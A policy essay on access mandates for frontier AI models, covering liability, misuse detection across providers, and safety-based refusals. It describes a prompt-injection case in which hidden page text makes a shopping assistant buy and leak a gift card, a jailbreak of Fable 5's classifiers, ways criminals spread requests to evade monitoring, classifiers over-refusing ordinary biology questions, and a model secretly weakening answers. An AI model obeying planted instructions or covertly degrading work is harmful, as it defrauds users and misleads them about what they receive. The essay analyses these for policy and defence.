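Suppose the page for the man's running shoes contains hidden instructions for any AI assistant to add a €500 gift card to the order and email the code to a stranger, and his assistant follows them. The fraudster is to blame but may be impossible to find, so the man will look for someone else to cover his loss.

The model provider trained a model that followed instructions hidden in a web page, and the website published those instructions. The operator let the assistant spend €500 although the man had set a limit of €100. If the assistant ordered through an MCP server, whoever runs the server may have accepted a purchase that the man's token did not authorize. Each of these parties could have prevented the loss, and each can blame the others.

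The operator usually has the weakest excuse, because it chose the model and decided what the assistant could do without asking. It could also have enforced the €100 limit with ordinary software, which hidden text can't override. Marro and Torr similarly propose having a separate program check each action against a signed list of permissions before the agent carries it out. But an operator can't fully protect a customer from a model that is easy to fool, and only the shop can remove the hidden text for everyone.

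The law doesn't clearly say how to divide the loss. The US appeals court left the question open in Perplexity's case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone whose only loss was €500 would probably have to rely on his contracts or on payment law.

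To find out what happened, an investigator would need records from all four.

| Party | Records it would need to keep | What it can't see by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model version, and the full input and output at each step | Whether the order went through, and often who the user is |
| Operator | The man's request, his spending limit, any confirmation, and each action with its time | How the model provider trained or changed the model |
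| Tool, such as an MCP server | Its description of each function at the time, the request it received and what it sent on | What the man originally asked for |
| Website | The page exactly as it served it, the order, the account and any agent identifier | Whether the man or an agent made the choice, if the agent didn't identify itself |

These records are of limited use unless someone can match them. The four companies would need to attach a common reference number to the purchase, or else match it by time and amount, which could confuse it with a similar one made in the same minute. The page is the easiest record to lose, because a shop may show different text to each visitor and the fraudster can delete the instruction an hour later. Keeping everything also creates a privacy risk, since screenshots of a logged-in shopping page show the man's address and past orders to anyone who steals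 them.

If the agent worked through the website, the shop wouldn't know to keep any special records. The operator's screenshots might not show the hidden text, even if the assistant had read it in the page's code. According to MCP Directory, MCP's 2026 plans include work on audit records, but these can't cover a purchase an agent makes without using the protocol.

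## How misuse is detected, and what changes when use is spread over many providers

The man with the unwanted gift card will complain to someone, and his complaint will start an investigation. But a fraudster who uses a model to write scam messages won't report himself, so the model's provider has to find him among its ordinary customers. The provider usually has only several weak clues, such as a new account, two odd requests and a payment card it has seen before, and these are of little use unless the same company holds them all.

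### Detection at a single provider

A provider can first check the account's details, which usually include an email address, a payment method and the network address the customer connects from. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so signs that an account operates from one of those countries count against the account. But customers can fake all of these details. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through household internet lines.

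Anthropic can make a suspicious customer prove their identity, and it bans those who fail, but it doesn't check everyone this way. In June it disabled Fable 5 for every user because the US export order covered foreign nationals and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Automated classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model and stop it from answering when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When they flag a request, a weaker Claude model answers it and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

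Classifiers miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This mostly affected people with ordinary questions about health and biology, nearly all of which Fable 5 refused to handle at first. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules in August and retrained it, which cut these refusals by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

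Even a good classifier can't find evidence that isn't in the request. In April 2026 a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps, and in two weeks the personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. The apps advertised their members as human and charged for messages. Claude's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the fraud.

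This is why providers store records. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default required all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and models of similar ability to be kept for 30 days, including those of business customers whose data it previously didn't keep. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under this rule in November. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each variation might look like an isolated oddity, but the attack is easy to recognize from the whole series. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, for instance when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

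Stored records also let a provider link accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. A prompt could look ordinary, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, and the accounts were detectable only because hundreds of them sent tens of thousands of versions of the same prompt.

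Human investigators then work out what the customer was doing. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant proposed to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system, and planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform disguised the scientists' location and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content of their requests.

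Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and the authorities. The operator was back within days. Because a banned user can open another account, the provider has to keep looking for the same behavior on new ones.

### What the threat reports count

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned others too, but only these had enough detail to study. About two-thirds of the 832 had used AI to write malware and other attack tools, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

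OpenAI has caught a similar mixture of misuse. In August it banned the accounts of a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. The network ran romance fraud and fake investments (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives had set up in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for.

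These reports cover only the misuse the companies caught, so they can't show what share of all misuse was caught. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection.

There is some evidence that strict safeguards push people towards weaker models. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models. A researcher who planned to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but used only two of its weakest models because classifiers on the better ones blocked that work. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its employees thought those had weaker safeguards.

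### What an intermediary hides and what it can see

All of this assumes that the provider can see the customer. Often it can't.

| Route to the model | What the model's developer sees | What the intermediary sees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account | The account, the payment details and the requests | There is no intermediary |
| Cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock | Not the requests | The cloud account, the requests and the customer's use of its other services |
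| Application | The text, under the application's key | Each user's account and history |
| Reseller | The text, under an account that mixes many customers | Who sent each request, if it keeps records |

On Bedrock, how much AWS stores for monitoring depends on the model. It stores all requests and answers for the Fable models for up to 30 days, only the traffic that a classifier has flagged for OpenAI's closed models, and nothing for Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Customers can use all three from one cloud account, and InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS recommended separate projects for Fable 5 so that other work could stay under zero retention. A criminal who used Opus for most of a job and Fable for the hardest part would leave only the Fable part in AWS's stored records.

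A cloud company may know things a model's developer doesn't. One cybercriminal in Anthropic's report had rented ten AWS machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords that programmers had left in the code. A developer sees only what such a person asks its model. A cloud company that hosted both the machines and the model could in principle see both activities, though its privacy promises to customers limit how closely it can look.

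An application maker has the best view of individual users. The company behind a contract-drafting tool can tell that one user out of thousands keeps asking about malware, and that the questions have nothing to do with contracts. The model's provider may see only some strange requests under the application's key. Some applications let users supply a key from their own account with the provider, which restores a direct relationship between user and provider. According to a reply in *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, Fable's 30-day retention rule applies whether or not users supply their own key, and regardless of their Cursor privacy setting.

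A reseller can make the provider's records misleading. Anthropic found an account, opened with a randomly generated email address, that relayed tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. In about an hour, one customer used it to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. If a classifier flags two requests from such an account, they may come from different people. Banning the account cuts off all its customers, some of whom may be honest.

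Theft has a similar effect. In another case, criminals used a legitimate business's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### An illustrative campaign

As an illustration, suppose a criminal's campaign takes 20 requests. A classifier has a 5% chance of flagging each request, independently of the others, and the provider's staff review a customer after two flags.

If all 20 requests go to one provider, the chance of no flags is 0.95²⁰, or 35.8%. The chance of exactly one flag is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or 37.7%. The provider therefore has about a 26% chance of getting at least two flags and reviewing the campaign.

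If the criminal instead sends five requests to each of four providers that share no information, each provider has only a 2.3% chance of recording two or more flags. The chance that at least one of the four reviews the campaign is 1 − 0.9774⁴, or about 9%. The campaign still produces one flag on average, but two flags trigger a review only if the same provider holds both. If the four providers pooled their flags and recognised the criminal as the same customer, the chance of a review would return to 26%.

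A provider could make up for this by reviewing every customer after a single flag. The chance of catching the campaign would then be 64%, however the criminal divided the requests. But staff would also review more honest customers. If 1,000 honest customers each make five requests and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of requests, staff would review about 49 customers under the one-flag rule and about one under the two-flag rule. A provider with millions of customers would carry out a very large number of pointless reviews, each with someone reading private text.

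Splitting a campaign among providers helps the criminal much less when the campaign is large. If 400 requests were split evenly among four providers, each provider on its own would have a 96% chance of reviewing the campaign. Splitting therefore mostly protects people who need only a few answers.

Real flags aren't independent, because a disguise that gets past a classifier once will probably get past it again. A campaign may therefore produce many flags or none. A sensible criminal also wouldn't divide the work evenly among providers, since the most incriminating requests could all go to the one with the weakest checks. Opening four accounts at one provider hides a campaign as well as using four providers does, until that provider links the accounts. One company can compare payment details and network addresses across its own accounts, but separate companies can do this only if they share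 that data.

### Distillation campaigns and their hidden customers

The largest body of published evidence on hidden customers comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic published counts for several distillation campaigns in 2026.

| Developers Anthropic named | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
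| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at its peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published |

OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a distillation campaign of its own, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

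The campaigns disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A programmer with a busy coding agent could plausibly make as many, so most of these accounts would not have stood out by volume. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. The networks also spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to another pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

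Some users of Moonshot's Kimi models were using Claude without knowing it. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of their requests to Anthropic and showed them Claude's answers. One user, whom Anthropic believes to be connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Because Moonshot had the customer relationship, Anthropic saw only the text and a fake account, most likely one that appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, and had to guess from the contents who had written the request.

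Anthropic identified the developers by comparing network addresses and other data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. As in the worked example, a provider could be more confident about a pattern when it knew what others had seen.

Outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts, and Anthropic has reasons to publicise the problem because it competes with these developers and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. But the counts show that fake accounts and resellers can hide customers on a very large scale. They show much less about how often providers catch small campaigns. Anthropic could find a developer that needed millions of answers because of that volume, but someone who buys an hour's access from the same reseller leaves far fewer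 traces.

### The case against a single monitor

Misuse is already spread over several models, so the worked example does not show that one provider should handle everything. OpenAI was "increasingly" seeing misuse that involved several models by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), and its February 2026 report adds that an operation may use different models at different points. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. The virology platform built software that sent more permissive models the prompts Claude would refuse. Before each release, a test checked that these prompts never reached Claude.

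Criminals can also avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own machines, and even an open-weight model hosted by a cloud company may get less scrutiny. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the storage rule it applies to OpenAI's closed models, although it hosts both. Distillation could make the problem worse. Anthropic expects models copied this way to lack the original's safeguards, and their developers can publish them. If an open-weight model does a task well enough, dividing closed-model customers among more companies weakens oversight of that task only slightly.

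Relying on one provider to detect misuse would also create a single point of failure. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. Anthropic concluded that the method unlocked nothing that weaker models couldn't already do, and trained a new classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time. This gap was minor, but another company had to report it. If nearly all use went through one provider's classifiers, a serious gap in them would affect nearly all use, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and access to find it.

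Having several providers monitor for misuse doesn't fully solve the problem of missed misuse, because a criminal can choose the provider with the weakest monitoring. Zhipu, for example, moved from Fable to less protected models. Competition among providers helps more when a model wrongly refuses a legitimate user. A biology teacher whom Fable 5 turned away in June could try another company's model.

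Central monitoring also reduces privacy. A provider stores all its users' conversations to find a few criminals, but a bank or law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company will hold their information. Securosis, a security research firm, objected to AWS's original rule for Fable 5, which let Anthropic receive customers' prompts. It said the rule removed much of the reason to use Bedrock.

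Anthropic responded to similar complaints with a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Eligible businesses will be able to keep the stored text in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems will still search it for patterns but will send warnings to the customer's staff, so no one at Anthropic needs to read it. Until the system is ready, many eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

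This should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's key, because the bank wants to know. It would work badly if the customer were the wrongdoer, because the warning could go to the people responsible. Limiting the option to established businesses reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because a large company can have a dishonest department.

The Moonshot case shows how much a central monitor can learn about strangers. Anthropic's investigators learned enough from the forwarded requests to describe the camera archive and report that one engineer had exposed working passwords from several Chinese companies. The users had chosen Kimi and had no way of knowing that an American company was receiving their data. The records included requests from ordinary customers as well as from a surveillance officer.

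### What a mandate would add

The reseller networks gained access to Anthropic's API, and the dating-app studio used three models, without any law requiring either. An access mandate would add to this existing fragmentation, so its effect should be measured against today's market, where a criminal can already choose among several providers.

In the worked example, going from one provider to two reduces the chance of a review from 26% to 16%. Going from four to five reduces it from about 9% to 7%. If a mandate helped one more frontier developer to enter, the loss of detection would be small compared with the loss already caused by the spread of use across existing providers. It would be larger if the new developer had weak safeguards, because criminals would send it more than a fifth of their requests.

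An equal-treatment rule for existing API customers might not spread use over more providers. If such a rule had preserved Windsurf's access to Claude, more of its users' requests would have stayed with Claude instead of moving to Gemini, under the same monitoring as before. A common request format would make it easier to divide work among providers, but the people who most want to evade detection have already written software to do this.

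Opening phones to rival assistants, as the Android decision does, could have more effect. Some requests that would have gone to Google will go to other companies, and a small assistant developer might run an open-weight model with few checks of its own. Google's certification terms deal mainly with risks to the phone's owner, so they may not make up for the missing checks.

The greatest risk to detection would come from a right to resell. An equal-treatment rule could create this right by accident if it counted resellers as customers, since a small reseller could then demand the same terms as a large one. A lawful reseller that gives its name and keeps records would be much easier to supervise than 20,000 fake accounts. But the provider would still see many people's requests under one account, and anyone trying to link two flagged requests to the same person would have to rely on the reseller's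 records.

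## Refusing access on safety or security grounds

A provider that suspects a reseller of hiding fraudsters will want to cut it off. Today it can usually do so under its own terms of service, without having to convince anyone else. An access mandate would require it to give a reason, so the law would have to settle which reasons count, who judges them and whether the reseller keeps its access in the meantime. Strict limits on refusal might force providers to sell dangerous capabilities to people they have good grounds to suspect, while loose limits could let a provider shut out any competitor by calling it a security risk.

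### Three kinds of exception

The DMA's integrity exception is the narrowest model because a gatekeeper must use facts an outsider could verify to show the Commission that there is a threat to the gatekeeper's own system.

EU competition law lets a dominant company refuse a customer if it can prove an "objective justification". Security can qualify, as the Android Auto judgment confirmed, but EU courts have been wary of companies that act as safety regulators. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, said it had restricted sales of its cartridges to protect people from other companies' unsafe nails. In 1991 the EU's Court of First Instance replied that dealing with dangerous products was a job for the authorities. A model provider could answer that its own product is the dangerous one, and that no authority yet decides who may use a model for hacking.

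Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality draft lets a provider refuse to serve a company that is controlled by a foreign adversary or appears on certain federal lists of sanctioned companies and security risks. The draft also protects compliance with laws, warrants and court orders.

The draft law's exception for misuse seems to contain a mistake. It states that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Taken literally, this excuses providers from stopping fraud, but the aim was evidently to let them stop it. A court would probably still let a provider refuse to serve a fraudster, because the main rule forbids only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination. Even so, anyone who copies the draft should correct the clause.

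The draft doesn't name an enforcer either. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission or another agency, perhaps with lawsuits by states and private parties. A consumer agency, a telecoms regulator and a judge could differ widely on how much danger justifies a refusal.

### Three customers

The table applies each exception to three customers, assuming that lawmakers had copied the DMA's clause into a law on models.

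| Customer | DMA integrity exception | Objective justification | Neutrality draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm under sanctions | Doesn't apply, but sanctions law may forbid the sale anyway | Strong if the law forbids the sale | Provider may refuse a firm on a US list |
| A security company that wants a model's strongest hacking abilities | Weak, because the danger is to other people's systems | Possible, if the provider proves the risk and no milder measure would work | Unclear, because the company isn't malicious |
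| A rival laboratory | Fails if the provider only distrusts it | Fails if rivalry is the only reason | Provider may refuse a rival controlled by a foreign adversary, but needs another reason to refuse others |

A sanctions list doesn't always settle whether a provider can refuse a firm, because governments keep different lists, and a firm that only the US has sanctioned may still have rights under EU law. Governments can also list a company for disputed reasons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 after a dispute over contract terms. If that counted as a federal finding of a security risk, the neutrality draft would let OpenAI refuse to serve Anthropic without giving any other reason.

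The security company is the hardest case. Its work may protect hospitals, but the same abilities could be used to shut them down, and neither use would harm the provider's own system. Under the neutrality draft, the provider could argue that vetted and unvetted companies are not "similarly situated", which would let it demand proof of identity and purpose. The provider would find it much harder to defend serving one vetted company and refusing another that met the same conditions.

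The draft's exception for deceptive activity covers a rival laboratory that opens thousands of fake accounts to copy a model, but not one that applies openly and promises not to train on the answers. A provider that doubts the promise could restrict how the rival uses the model, as OpenAI did with SpaceX, before refusing access altogether.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can also decide who gets a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had the full set of classifiers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software.

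On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the US and those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

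Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which turned out to be the one Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

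Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. Intermediaries made nationality even harder to check. In a guide for customers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that foreign employees might reach the models through internal tools, autonomous agents or any system that sent requests to them.

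The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick cited a power over emerging technologies and a rule on military intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously been used to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

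Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. In Kahn's account, others said Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a formal review, and said the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). The government may have had good evidence, but it published nothing that would let outsiders judge whether it did.

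### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The general public worldwide | The approved US organisations, with others to follow |

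The organisations approved on 26 June operated or defended critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A company that had rebuilt its defences around Mythos 5 could therefore lose access again even if it had done nothing wrong.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocked Amazon's method but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks (ways of bypassing safeguards), and supply staff and computing power for joint research.

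After the controls ended, Mythos 5 still wasn't available to everyone who wanted it. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, at home and abroad. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. After the Anthropic order, developers had a strong reason to take part, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process.

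### An EU duty to supply and a US order to stop

Suppose a French company had a right under EU law to use Fable 5 when Lutnick's letter arrived. Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties in the US if it had kept supplying the company, and could have faced an EU fine if it had stopped. A contract with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, the official provider of its models in the EU, wouldn't have helped, because the order covered foreigners everywhere.

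The outcome would depend on the type of mandate. Anthropic cut off Americans and Europeans alike on 12 June, which would have broken a duty to supply the model but not a simple equal-treatment rule. On 26 June, some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while similar European ones could not have it. An equal-treatment rule would then have required Anthropic to give those European organisations access, which the US order prohibited.

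The DMA's existing exemptions would be poorly suited to this situation. Losing one model for 18 days might not threaten the viability of a gatekeeper's business. To grant the public-security exemption, the Commission would have to decide that supplying the model was dangerous, and a US letter without evidence would be weak support for that decision.

A workable law would excuse a provider from granting access for as long as a foreign order made supply illegal. The provider would have to show the Commission the order, restrict only the customers and models it covered, and restore access when it ended. The Commission would check that the order existed and that the provider had interpreted it no more broadly than necessary. The US government could therefore suspend a European right of access. But Europe can't realistically force an American company to commit a crime at home, so customers would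 still need a second supplier.

### Vetted access to the strongest abilities

Staged access gives the security company an option between full access and refusal. In September 2026 Anthropic replaced its June models with Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. The two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models, a Life Sciences Verification Program gave approved researchers wider access in biology, and a Cyber Verification Program was to do the same for security work "in the near future".

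Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.1, and every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan could use it while outside companies were waiting for direct access to the model through the cyber programme. A company that sells a competing scanner might reasonably object.

Safety may justify the difference, because Claude Security gives the model a defensive task and prompts a person to review the repairs, whereas someone with direct access could ask it to plan an attack. But a competitor could build its scanner with the same limits. An equal-treatment rule should let a vetted competitor that accepts those limits use the same model as Anthropic's product.

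Vetting is also limited by the information a provider can get. It is easy to check that a security company exists, but harder to know whether one of its employees will use the model to attack a network without permission. Providers therefore need to keep monitoring customers after approving them, and be able to withdraw access quickly. Small companies may struggle to supply the paperwork, so a vetting programme designed for banks could exclude the startups that an access mandate was meant to help.

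### Europe's wait for Mythos

European institutions had already seen why early access matters. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, mostly to American companies and agencies. The model found weaknesses in systems that European banks and governments used every day, but no European institution could see the findings, according to The Next Web. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were among those who demanded access.

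Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test Mythos, but the EU had to negotiate for access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would obtain Mythos, "if needed", once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. Those powers let the Commission evaluate a model, but would not entitle a European bank to use one to defend itself.

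At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). The two sides still had to agree on secure access, including how far Anthropic could see into European systems (heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*). Then the US order stopped all access. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the selected partners did (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not yet use (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026)).

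It is hard to say how much Anthropic, the US government and Europe's own security conditions each contributed to the delay. To enforce an access rule, a regulator would need dated records of the application, the conditions each side set and any government order, or each party could blame the others.

Europe's difficulty also suggests that vetting by the provider alone has limits. An American company may choose partners that make sense for its own business and still leave out the agency responsible for defending hundreds of millions of Europeans. A mandate could reserve access for public bodies with defensive duties, subject to the same security checks as other partners, without opening the model to every applicant.

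### Fable 5's limits on AI development

Anthropic also restricted work much closer to its own commercial interests. At launch, Fable 5 had safeguards against requests aimed at developing frontier language models. These covered designing AI chips and building the systems that prepare data and train a model across many machines. Ordinary programming and most AI research were supposed to be unaffected.

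Unlike the classifiers for hacking and biology, these safeguards made Fable 5 itself less helpful without notifying the user. Anthropic could change the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small fine-tuned modification. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives the company's reasons. Anthropic feared that its model would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It also wanted a technical barrier against those most willing to break its ban on developing competing models. However, a heading elsewhere in the document calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards".

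The policy drew fierce criticism. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that it seemed more about protecting Anthropic's position than about safety. He didn't object in the same way to the visible limits on hacking and biology, and asked why the limit on AI development couldn't be visible too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts other critics' worry that hidden limits would spoil academic tests of the model, because a researcher might publish a low score without knowing that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answers.

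The most important objection for an access law came from Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic was still free to use its best model for its own frontier research. If faster AI development is dangerous, Anthropic's research adds to the danger too. The company could reply that it has better safeguards than its competitors. That would justify refusing a careless laboratory, but not a blanket restriction that included laboratories able to show their safeguards were as good.

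Anthropic backed down within two days of the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and began sending flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did for hacking. API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to build well. A hidden one could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. This is a real technical advantage, but it left customers paying for answers they couldn't trust.

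The restriction itself remained, though Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an analysis of the system card, defended Anthropic's right to stop competitors from using its product to develop frontier models, even if part of the reason was commercial. That position is reasonable under today's law, but commercial reasons would no longer justify the restriction under an equal-treatment mandate.

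### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A refusal can protect the public and hurt a competitor at the same time, so a regulator would do better to ask whether the safety reason alone would justify the refusal than to try to discover the motives of the provider's executives.

A provider should publish which abilities it restricts, what a customer must show to get them, and how it will treat new evidence. Anthropic disclosed its limits on AI development, but on page 13 of a 319-page document. The neutrality draft's requirement to publish policies might not have revealed the problem, because the general policy was public and only its use against a particular customer was secret. Customers also need notice each time a provider refuses a request or weakens an answer.

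After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would score low on added ability. Publishing such criteria would make it harder to shut down one company's model over a weakness that its competitors' models shared. A classifier's exact settings should stay confidential, because publishing them would help people evade it.

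If a provider refuses an outside security company access to a model capability because it is too dangerous, the provider's own security product should not offer that capability on easier terms. The provider could justify a difference by showing that its product has limits the outside company refused to accept. The same rule should apply to AI development in the provider's own laboratory. A provider that blocked other laboratories from work it continued itself would have to explain which of its precautions they lacked, and offer access to any laboratory that adopted them.

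Governments should meet this standard too. During the suspension, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask whether other public models had the same ability, whether he had tested every model against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. A European regulator could put these questions to a provider that had refused a competitor access.

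Someone other than the provider should review the evidence for a refusal, including evidence too sensitive to publish. In the EU, the AI Office could do this with technical help from ENISA. In the US, the Commerce Department has testers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says they agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the change, but the same department had ordered the suspension. The reviewer should therefore be independent of both the provider and the officials who imposed the restriction.

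Whether a customer has access during the review should depend on how serious the possible harm is. The provider could later compensate a wrongly refused customer for lost time and money, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital. For a short list of dangerous abilities, the provider should be able to refuse access immediately and send its reasons to the reviewer within days. In an ordinary dispute about a coding application, the customer should keep its access until the reviewer decides.

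A safety restriction should expire unless the provider renews it with current evidence. The suspension began with a method that made Fable 5 find flaws in software. Less than three months later, Anthropic let all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code, although it still blocked other risky security work. An ability can become ordinary within a few months as weaker models gain it and safeguards improve.

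A three-month limit would suit most refusals based on a model's abilities, with an earlier review if a freely available model could do the same. A refusal based on a customer's conduct could last longer, because a laboratory that used fake accounts doesn't become trustworthy after three months. A refusal based on sanctions should end when the sanctions do.

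## Ways to keep oversight when access is shared

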